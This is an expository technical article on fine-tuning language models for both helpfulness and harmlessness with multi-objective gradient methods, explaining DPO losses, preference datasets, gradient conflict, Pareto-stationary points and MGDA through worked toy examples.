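# Training a language model to be helpful and harmless with multi-objective gradient methods: Pareto-stationary points and bounds on drift

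## Training one model to be both helpful and harmless

Developers of chat assistants usually train a language model on two objectives at once, helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked, and harmlessness is how far it avoids causing or encouraging harm. Each objective has a loss, a number that falls as the model's answers improve on that objective, and each loss gives a direction for changing the model's parameters. Multi-objective gradient methods compute both directions at every training step and combine them into a single update, usually with a proof about where training can converge. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods to work by Fliege and Svaiter in 2000 and applies a descendant of them to helpfulness and harmlessness.

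The same set of parameters has to handle requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and requests where they agree. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) illustrates the conflict with a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. An accurate step-by-step answer counts as helpful but extremely harmful, while a refusal is safe but useless to the user. If a user instead asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, an accurate answer is both more helpful and safer, because a wrong one could put someone in hospital.

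The tension in the first request comes partly from how helpfulness is defined. Ji and colleagues told their annotators to judge helpfulness only by quality, clarity and relevance, regardless of the consequences, so a good drug recipe scores well. Defining helpfulness to exclude dangerous answers would remove the conflict from the labels, but it would also hide the conflict from anyone who wanted to control it.

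### The two datasets

Training data for both objectives consists mostly of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label for the better one. Researchers collect the labels in two different ways.

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took red-teaming prompts, which people had written to provoke bad behaviour, and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write several answers to each. Annotators first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with every safe answer placed above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons for each of the two aims. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a related dataset with 44,600 prompts, 19 harm categories and 166,800 preference comparisons, some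 with separate labels for the two aims and some with a single overall label. Papers do not always distinguish the two datasets. Chen and colleagues, for instance, describe their BeaverTails labels as coming from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Each pair of answers gets one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the two can contradict each other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two answers to the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while answer B complies with a complete and well-organised reply. The helpfulness label favours B and the harmlessness label favours A.

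Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected HH-RLHF at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The dataset consists of two separate sets of conversations, with no such double labels. In one set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to draw out harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* one, so that the conversation kept getting worse. Researchers now reverse that choice when they use the harmlessness data, and *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes the safer answer as the preferred one. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, but later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues came to think that steering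 conversations in opposite directions had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others against doing so.

Both datasets are noisy records of what people want. BeaverTails annotators agreed with each other on the more helpful answer 62.39% of the time and on the more harmless one 60.91% of the time, while random choices would agree about half the time. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

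The labels are also relative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to screen about 43,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and found the chosen answer unsafe in 82.2% of them, because annotators had marked the *safer* answer, which could still be unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the same screen classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe; many had been rejected for being less helpful. Only 11.8% of all the pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. This varies by subset, and many harmlessness pairs in the PKU-SafeRLHF subset used in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* do set a refusal against a plainly unsafe reply. A falling harmlessness loss therefore means that the model increasingly favours the less harmful of two answers, though both may be harmful.

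### From preferences to a loss

One way to use preference pairs is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

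Fitting means adjusting the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. When helpfulness and harmlessness are labeled separately, developers can fit a separate model for each. Dai and colleagues fit a reward model to the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" to the harmlessness labels. The cost is higher for more harmful answers, and zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe.

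In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Almost everyone adds a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Writing $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

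Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they coincide, and $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. For two aims, the common method replaces $r$ with a weighted sum $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$ and keeps the penalty, as *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes. Dai and colleagues instead maximise the helpfulness reward subject to a limit on the expected harmfulness score, and adjust the weight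 on that score during training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

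$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right].$$

The margin $m$ is positive when training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference model. At the first step the model equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever the starting model and labels. A very cautious model and a reckless one therefore begin with the same harmlessness loss, because the loss measures change since the start, not how harmless the model already was.

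Chen and colleagues define one DPO loss per objective, each with its own preferred and rejected answers. Below, $L_1$ is the helpfulness loss and $L_2$ is the harmlessness loss.

### What one training step does to each loss

The gradient of a loss, $g = \nabla L(\theta)$, lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the parameters the opposite way, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of each step. The inner product of two vectors, $g \cdot d$, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

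These are enough to predict what a step for one objective does to the other. As *Recon* (2023) sets out for learning several tasks at once, a small step down $g_1$ changes the second loss by

$$L_2(\theta - \eta g_1) - L_2(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2 .$$

If $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, the right-hand side is positive and $L_2$ rises, which is called gradient conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) tests for it using the sign of the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is the same as the sign of $g_1 \cdot g_2$.

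The accuracy of the prediction depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the step. A loss is smooth, or has a Lipschitz gradient, if its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved: $\|\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta')\| \le \ell \|\theta - \theta'\|$ for some constant $\ell$. The error in predicting the effect of a step $-\eta d$ is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell\eta^2\|d\|^2$, which shrinks faster than the predicted change as $\eta$ gets smaller. Convexity is a separate property that affects where training ends. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Neural network losses are non-convex, so a point with zero gradient can be a poor solution. Chen and colleagues assume smoothness but not convexity in their convergence proof.

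The simplest way to train on both objectives is the weighted sum, which papers often call linear scalarisation:

$$L_w = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2, \qquad g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2, \qquad w_1, w_2 \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

A step down $g_0$ lowers $L_w$ if the learning rate is small enough. Its effect on harmlessness alone is

$$-\eta\, g_2 \cdot g_0 = -\eta\left(w_1\, g_1 \cdot g_2 + w_2 \|g_2\|^2\right),$$

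and this is a rise in the loss whenever the gradients conflict strongly enough to make the bracket negative. Take a toy model with two parameters, equal weights, $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Then $g_0 = (1.5, 0.5)$. To first order a step lowers the helpfulness loss by $6\eta$ and raises the harmlessness loss by $\eta$. The weighted sum has improved by $2.5\eta$, and the model has become worse on harmlessness.

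Whether the weighted sum hurts an objective depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. With equal weights and gradients of equal length, the bracket can never be negative, however sharply the gradients conflict. The weighted sum therefore hurts one objective only when the other has the longer gradient or the larger weight. In the toy example this harm is avoidable, because a step down $(1, 2)$ lowers both losses. Multi-objective gradient methods search for directions that lower every loss, and a point where none exists is called Pareto-stationary.

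### Three meanings of "conflict"

Papers on this subject use "conflict" to mean opposite labels on a pair of responses, opposing gradients at a training step, or a trade-off between finished models. Finding one of these conflicts is often only weak evidence that another exists.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favour opposite answers in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. They write that the two DPO losses on such a pair satisfy $L_1 = -L_2$, which cannot be literally true, since both losses are positive. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the more helpful answer, the losses are $-\log \sigma(m)$ for helpfulness and $-\log \sigma(-m)$ for harmlessness. Their gradients do point in opposite directions, but they have equal length only at $m = 0$. With weights $w_1$ and $1 - w_1$, the weighted sum is smallest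 where $\sigma(m) = w_1$, so the weights determine how far the model shifts towards either answer. With equal weights the minimum is at $m = 0$, where the reference model starts, so the pair alone would not change the model.

Gradient conflict is a property of one moment in training, and it concerns averages over many pairs. At the first DPO step every margin is zero and the arithmetic is short. Let $a$ be the contribution to the average gradient of $m$ from pairs whose labels agree, and $b$ the contribution from pairs whose labels disagree. Then $g_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$ and $g_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$, which gives

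$$g_1 \cdot g_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\right).$$

The gradients conflict if the combined gradient of the disagreeing pairs is larger than that of the agreeing pairs. The 53.83% figure does not determine which is larger, because gradients that point in scattered directions largely cancel when added. In HH-RLHF, each comparison has only one label, so opposite labels cannot occur, but the gradients from the dataset's two sets of conversations can still conflict.

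There is a trade-off between finished models when, past some point, training can't produce a model that improves on one objective without losing on the other. Li and colleagues illustrate this in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* with two specialists trained from a model that scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on helpfulness alone gave scores of 9.52 and −11.77, and training on harmlessness alone gave −7.21 and 13.05. These results don't show how good a single compromise model could be, so the size of the trade-off has to be measured separately.

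Counting gradient conflicts does not supply that measurement either. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) trained models on an equally weighted sum of losses, recorded the share of conflicting gradient pairs in every epoch, and found that this share correlated poorly with model performance. The experiments covered learning across tasks and domains and used no preference data, so the link could still be closer for helpfulness and harmlessness. Showing this would require measuring the finished models as well as the gradients.

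## What a Pareto-stationary point is, and which bad outcomes qualify

Most convergence proofs for multi-objective gradient methods show that training approaches a Pareto-stationary point. These points include good compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness, but also models that are needlessly bad at one or both, so such a proof does not by itself guarantee a good model.

### Dominance, optimality and stationarity

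With two losses, one model may be better on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, and then neither is better overall. The comparison has a clear winner only when one model dominates the other. Parameters $\theta'$ dominate $\theta$ if

$$L_1(\theta') \le L_1(\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad L_2(\theta') \le L_2(\theta),$$

with at least one of the inequalities strict. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other parameter setting dominates it. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, also defines a weaker property. A model is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other setting is strictly better on every loss at once. Such a model can still leave a free improvement on the table, because another model might match it on one loss and beat it on the other.

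Nobody can compare a neural network with every other setting of its parameters, so gradient methods rely on a local test that uses only the gradients at the current setting. A point is Pareto-stationary if it has no common descent direction, meaning no direction $d$ with both $g_1 \cdot d < 0$ and $g_2 \cdot d < 0$. Some papers, including the one by Chen and colleagues, use the term "Pareto-critical" instead.

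Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, start from a definition that looks quite different. For them a point is Pareto-stationary if some convex combination of the gradients is zero, that is, if there are weights with

$$\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2 = 0, \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1.$$

With a single loss this reduces to the familiar condition that the gradient is zero.

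### Why the two definitions agree

Sampaio derives the equivalence from Gordan's theorem, a classical result about systems of linear inequalities. The geometric argument below is close to one in *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026).

Suppose first that $\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2 = 0$ and that some direction $d$ lowers both losses. Then $\lambda_1\, g_1 \cdot d + \lambda_2\, g_2 \cdot d$ is negative, because both inner products are negative and at least one weight is positive. But this sum equals $(\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2) \cdot d$, which is zero, so no such $d$ exists.

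Now suppose that no convex combination is zero, and let $v$ be the shortest one. Moving a small fraction $s$ of the way from $v$ towards $g_1$ gives another convex combination, which cannot be shorter than $v$:

$$\|v + s(g_1 - v)\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2s\, v \cdot (g_1 - v) + s^2 \|g_1 - v\|^2 \ge \|v\|^2 .$$

Subtracting $\|v\|^2$, dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ shrink to zero gives $v \cdot g_1 \ge \|v\|^2 > 0$. The same steps give $v \cdot g_2 \ge \|v\|^2$. The direction $-v$ therefore lowers both losses, which makes it a common descent direction. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses $-v$ as its update. The same argument holds for any number of objectives.

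With two objectives, the convex combinations of $g_1$ and $g_2$ form the straight segment between them. The point is Pareto-stationary if this segment passes through the origin, which happens only if one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. In the earlier toy model, $g_1 = (4,0)$ and $g_2 = (-1,1)$, so the segment does not pass through the origin and a step could lower both losses. If $g_2$ were $(-1,0)$, the weights 0.2 and 0.8 would cancel the gradients and the point would be Pareto-stationary. Gradient conflict is a much weaker condition, because it only requires an angle of more than 90 degrees between the gradients.

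### Weights that nobody chose

The vector $\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2$ is the gradient of the weighted sum $\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$. Every Pareto-stationary point is therefore a stationary point of some weighted sum, and Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, use exactly this as their definition. The weights $\lambda$ depend on the gradients at the place where training stops, and they need not match the weights $w$ that a developer had in mind. When neither gradient is zero, the requirement that they cancel fixes the weights:

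$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\| + \|g_2\|}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_1\| + \|g_2\|}.$$

MGDA gives the larger weight to the loss with the shorter gradient. A developer who wants helpfulness and harmlessness to count equally may therefore end up with a model that is stationary for a 95-to-5 split, and a guarantee of Pareto-stationarity would hold for either split. Chen and colleagues object that MGDA may converge to arbitrary Pareto-stationary points that ignore the user's chosen trade-off. Ye and Liu note that MGDA's end point depends on where training starts, in a way that is hard to control.

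Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) give some practical evidence of the mismatch in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. They point out that MGDA can stop at every stationary point of the plain sum of the losses and at many other points. When they trained networks on CelebA, an image dataset with 40 classification tasks, MGDA had one of the two longest summed gradients late in training among the methods they compared, and a higher total loss than training on the plain sum. So MGDA was heading somewhere other than a stationary point of the equally weighted sum. However, these gradients came from small batches of data, and the measurement doesn't establish that MGDA had reached a Pareto-stationary point. Kurin and colleagues also regard the effect as possibly useful, since stopping short of the minimum can reduce overfitting.

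### A pair of answers for which every model qualifies

Suppose the dataset contains only the pair of replies to "How to become a serial killer", whose two labels disagree. As before, the losses are $L_1 = -\log \sigma(m)$ and $L_2 = -\log \sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is now the DPO margin in favour of complying. Raising $m$ always lowers $L_1$ and raises $L_2$, so no value of $m$ dominates any other, and every value is Pareto-optimal. This includes $m = 0$, which is the untrained reference model, $m = 10$, where the model has moved strongly towards complying, and $m = -10$, where it has moved just as strongly towards refusing.

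A weighted sum is minimised at a single margin, where $\sigma(m)$ equals the weight on helpfulness. For a weight of 0.8, that margin is $m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. Conversely, any margin $m$ minimises the weighted sum that puts weight $\sigma(m)$ on helpfulness. A model at $m = 3$ is therefore optimal for a helpfulness weight of about 0.95, whether or not the developer wanted that weight. A method that moves only when both losses fall would stay at the reference model, $m = 0$, even if the developer preferred the 0.8 weighting.

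This example is extreme because its only pair has opposite labels. If every pair in a larger dataset had opposite labels, the two gradients would also be opposites at the first step, and training could stop before the first update. Real datasets also contain pairs whose labels agree. Unless the combined gradient of these pairs is zero or collinear with that of the disagreeing pairs, the two objectives have a common descent direction at the start.

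Ye and Liu observe that the Pareto-optimal set usually contains infinitely many models, typically forming a curve when there are two objectives, and that Pareto optimality alone provides no way to choose among them. Models at the ends of that curve can be extreme. If a single model has the lowest possible helpfulness loss, it is Pareto-optimal however harmful it is, because every other model is worse on helpfulness. The helpfulness specialist described earlier is the kind of model found near that end.

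### A stationary point that is worse on both losses

Pareto-optimal points are always Pareto-stationary, because otherwise a small enough step along a common descent direction would reduce both losses. *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) notes that this also holds for points that are only weakly optimal within a small neighbourhood.

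The converse, that a Pareto-stationary point is weakly Pareto-optimal, needs convexity. Suppose both losses are convex and their gradients, weighted by $\lambda$, sum to zero. The weighted sum $\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$ is then convex too, so its stationary point is a global minimum. A model that was strictly better on both losses would have a lower weighted sum, which is impossible, so the point is weakly Pareto-optimal. Hu and colleagues add that strict convexity makes it fully Pareto-optimal. The two losses in the serial-killer example are strictly convex in $m$, which is why every stationary point there was also Pareto-optimal.

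Language-model losses are not convex in the parameters. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, states that for neural networks the algorithms with convergence proofs guarantee only Pareto-stationary points. A small example with one parameter $t$ illustrates what can go wrong:

$$f_1(t) = \frac{(t^2 - 4)^2}{16} + 0.2t, \qquad f_2(t) = \frac{\big((t - 0.2)^2 - 4\big)^2}{16} + 0.2t .$$

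Each loss has two valleys separated by a hump. The term $0.2t$ tilts both curves so that the left valley is lower, and $f_2$ is $f_1$ with its valleys shifted slightly to the right. Because the shift is small, roughly the same models are good under both losses.

| $t$ | Slope of $f_1$ | Slope of $f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.20 | −0.26 | −0.40 | −0.36 | Pareto-optimal |
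| 0.3 | −0.09 | +0.10 | 1.02 | 1.06 | Pareto-stationary, dominated |
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Pareto-stationary, dominated |

At $t = 2$ the slopes have opposite signs. Moving left would raise $f_2$ and moving right would raise $f_1$, so the point is Pareto-stationary, even though both losses are about 0.8 lower at $t = -2$. Every point from about $t = 1.89$ to $t = 2.09$, between the bottoms of the two right-hand valleys, is also Pareto-stationary and worse on both losses than $t = -2$. A method that starts to the right of the hump, takes small steps and never raises either loss will end up in that interval, and its gradients will contain no information about the better valley.

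Ordinary gradient descent on a weighted sum of the objectives can get stuck at $t = 2$, just as multi-objective methods can. The point is a local minimum of the sum with weights of about 0.42 on $f_1$ and 0.58 on $f_2$.

The point $t = 0.3$ is Pareto-stationary even though it lies near the top of the hump, where both losses are more than twice as high as at $t = 2$. The two losses peak at about 0.20 and 0.40, and between those peaks one loss falls as the other rises. The whole interval is therefore stationary, and a method that never raises either loss cannot leave it. With a single loss, the only stationary point on the hump would be its peak, and a run that started slightly to either side would move away. Gradient descent on the equally weighted sum would move left from $t = 0.3$ into the better valley, but right from $t = 0.31$ into the worse one. Training would reach this interval only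 by starting there or by landing in it after a large step.

Every point strictly inside these intervals is also locally Pareto optimal, since any small move makes one loss worse. Papers handle this differently. Ye and Liu treat global optimality as unattainable for deep networks and use "Pareto optimum" to mean a local one unless they specify otherwise. By their definition, $t = 2$ and $t = 0.3$ are both Pareto optima.

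Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, built a similar trap in two dimensions. Their main loss has two valleys, and only one is also a minimum of the secondary loss. From three starting points, a weighted sum, MGDA and three other multi-objective methods all stopped at a Pareto-stationary point where the secondary loss was still above zero. Their own method, designed to give one objective priority, reached the better valley.

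They call a point where non-zero gradients cancel a "conflict equilibrium" and treat it as a failure, but their simplest example suggests it need not be one. With $L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, the gradients at $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ are $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so they cancel. That point is Pareto-optimal, and it is the natural compromise between two targets that no single $\theta$ can hit. Gradients also cancel at a trap like $t = 2$, and a developer can distinguish a trap from a sensible compromise only by finding a better model elsewhere.

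### Flat objectives, saddle points and shared failures

A point also qualifies whenever one of the gradients is zero, regardless of the other. The weights are then one on the stationary loss and zero on the other, so the implied weighted sum leaves out the other objective. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) finds that no other weights cancel the gradients in this case.

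This can happen even with convex losses. Let the harmlessness loss be $L_2 = x^2$ and the helpfulness loss be $L_1 = (x - 1)^2 + y^2$, where $x$ affects both objectives and $y$ affects only helpfulness. For example, $y$ could represent the quality of answers to innocuous questions, with zero as the best value. At $x = 0$, $y = 5$, the harmlessness loss is zero and cannot fall, so no direction improves both losses and the point is Pareto-stationary. The helpfulness loss there is 26. Setting $y = 0$ would cut it to 1 without raising the harmlessness loss, but the definition excludes a point only if some direction lowers *every* loss.

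A model that refuses everything can fit the same pattern. If refusals earn the harmlessness reward model's highest score, a model that always refuses maximizes the expected score, so the gradient of that expectation is zero. A language model never gives refusals a probability of exactly one, so in practice it would approach this point without reaching it. Adding a KL penalty to the harmlessness objective would make the gradient nonzero there, because the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model.

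The same thing happens under DPO for a different reason. Each pair's contribution to the gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which is about 0.00005 when the margin $m$ is 10. Once the margins are large on every harmlessness pair, the harmlessness gradient nearly vanishes, however unhelpful the model has become. But a model that refuses everything may not have large margins, because the margin depends only on how the model ranks the two recorded answers, and both may be attempts to comply.

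A point where both gradients are zero is Pareto-stationary for any choice of weights. Such points include saddle points, from which a loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and maxima that the losses share. The first-order test uses only gradients, so it can't distinguish a maximum from a minimum.

Sampaio gives a construction that turns any such point into a whole family of Pareto-stationary ones. For two objectives and a fixed constant $\gamma > 0$, it takes the form

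$$f_i(u, v) = g(u) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(v - a_i)^2, \qquad i = 1, 2,$$

where both objectives share the function $g$ and differ only in their preferred value $a_i$ of the second parameter. Every convex combination of the gradients has $g'(u)$ as its first entry, so the gradients can cancel only if $g'(u) = 0$. The second entries cancel whenever $v$ lies between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The Pareto-stationary points are therefore exactly those that combine a stationary point of $g$, good or bad, with a value of $v$ between the two targets. Sampaio uses the construction to prove limits on how fast any algorithm can converge, but it also describes a plausible failure. If $g$ stood for a skill that both objectives need, such as understanding the prompt, training could settle on a reasonable balance between helpfulness and harmlessness while the model remained poor at that skill.

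### Nearly stationary points and the scale of the losses

Training runs for a finite number of steps, so proofs usually bound how far a point is from being Pareto-stationary. The usual measure is the length of the shortest convex combination of the gradients, which Sampaio calls the Pareto stationarity gap:

$$\mathcal{G}(\theta) = \min_{\lambda} \|\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2\| .$$

*MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a point as $\epsilon$-accurate if $\mathcal{G}^2 \le \epsilon^2$. Other papers, such as *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026), state their bounds for $\mathcal{G}^2$ itself. If that bound is 0.01, the gap $\mathcal{G}$ is only guaranteed to be at most 0.1.

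Exact stationarity doesn't depend on the units of the losses. Multiplying $L_2$ by 100 makes $g_2$ a hundred times longer, but if $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ cancelled the old gradients, then weights in the ratio $\lambda_1 : \lambda_2/100$ cancel the new ones. The gap itself does change. Take perpendicular gradients of lengths $a$ and $b$, for which

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{ab}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}} .$$

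With $a = b = 1$, the gap is about 0.71, and a step along $-(1,1)$ lowers both losses. Dividing the harmlessness loss by 100 shrinks the gap to about 0.01, which is below a threshold of $\epsilon = 0.05$, even though the model is unchanged and the same step would still lower both losses.

Gradient length depends on scale in single-objective training too, but with several objectives, one short gradient is enough to make the gap small. The gap is never larger than the length of the shortest gradient, because a combination can put all its weight on that gradient. If the harmlessness gradient has length 0.01, the gap is at most 0.01, however steep the helpfulness loss is.

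Ordinary settings can have this effect. At the first DPO step, each gradient is proportional to $\beta$, the KL penalty coefficient, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 for both losses makes the same starting model look ten times closer to Pareto-stationary. A reported gap therefore means little without the scale of each loss and the lengths of the separate gradients.

One remedy is to rescale the gradients before combining them. Kurin and colleagues note that practical versions of MGDA do this and still converge to Pareto-stationary points. If both gradients have length one and the angle between them is $\phi$, the gap is $\cos(\phi/2)$, which depends only on direction. It is about 0.71 for perpendicular gradients and 0.09 at 170 degrees. But a loss that is almost flat then counts as much as a steep one, and the direction of its nearly zero gradient is hard to estimate reliably.

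Even with a sensible scale, a small gap is evidence of a model's quality only under further assumptions. For convex losses, Sampaio shows that no other model can improve every loss at once by more than $\mathcal{G}(\theta)$ times the distance from $\theta$ to the farthest of the weighted sums' minimisers. No such bound holds without convexity. In the two-valley example, the gap is zero at $t = 2$, yet moving to $t = -2$ would lower both losses by at least 0.79.

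## Finding a direction that improves both objectives

At a point that is not Pareto-stationary, many directions lower both losses. With the toy gradients $g_1 = (4,0)$ for helpfulness and $g_2 = (-1,1)$ for harmlessness, steps along $-(1,2)$ and $-(1,3)$ both do this. MGDA chooses the direction in which the slower-falling loss falls as fast as possible.

### The best worst case

Along a direction $d$ of length at most one, loss $i$ falls at the rate $-g_i \cdot d$. The problem to solve is therefore

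$$\max_{\|d\| \le 1} \; \min_{i=1,2} \; (-g_i \cdot d).$$

This has as many unknowns as the model has parameters, often billions, but the answer comes from $v$, the shortest convex combination of the gradients. To see why, take any such $d$ and any weights $\lambda$. The smaller of two rates can't exceed their weighted average, so

$$\min_i\, (-g_i \cdot d) \;\le\; -(\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2) \cdot d \;\le\; \|\lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2\| .$$

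The second inequality holds because $d$ has length at most one. The weights were arbitrary, so no direction has a worst-case rate above $\|v\|$. The direction $-v/\|v\|$ reaches that limit because, as shown earlier, $v \cdot g_i \ge \|v\|^2$ for both losses, and dividing by $\|v\|$ gives each loss a rate of at least $\|v\|$.

Finding the best direction and the shortest combination are thus dual problems with the same value. With two objectives, the only unknown in the second problem is the weight $\lambda_1$. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) starts from these two problems to fine-tune language models with one DPO loss per objective.

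The idea is older than the name. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, proposed a descent method for several objectives that needs no weights or ranking, and proved that it converges to points satisfying a first-order necessary condition for Pareto optimality. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, write its direction as the solution of

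$$\min_d \; \Big\{ \max_i \; g_i \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 \Big\}.$$

The extra term sets the length of the update. Among directions of length $s$, the best value is $-s\|v\| + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$, which is smallest at $s = \|v\|$. The solution is $-v$, so the updates shrink as training approaches a Pareto-stationary point.

Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, constructed a common descent direction and proved convergence to a Pareto-stationary point. He had introduced the algorithm in a 2009 research report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, for design problems with several disciplines. In that report, MGDA was a preliminary "cooperative" phase that improved every criterion. Once the design reached the Pareto set, the optimisation either stopped or moved to a competitive phase, a game between the disciplines, so MGDA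 was not originally meant to settle the trade-off by itself.

### Two objectives

For two gradients, $\|\lambda_1 g_1 + (1-\lambda_1) g_2\|^2$ is a quadratic in $\lambda_1$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{\|g_1\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}.$$

If the gradients conflict, both numerators are positive and the formula applies unchanged. If one weight is negative, which can happen only when the gradients broadly agree, MGDA sets it to zero and uses only the shorter gradient.

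In the toy model, $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -4$, $\|g_1\|^2 = 16$, $\|g_2\|^2 = 2$ and $\|g_1 - g_2\|^2 = 26$. The weights are therefore $\lambda_1 = 6/26 = 3/13$ and $\lambda_2 = 20/26 = 10/13$, and

$$v = \tfrac{3}{13}(4,0) + \tfrac{10}{13}(-1,1) = \left(\tfrac{2}{13}, \tfrac{10}{13}\right), \qquad g_1 \cdot v = g_2 \cdot v = \tfrac{8}{13} \approx 0.62 .$$

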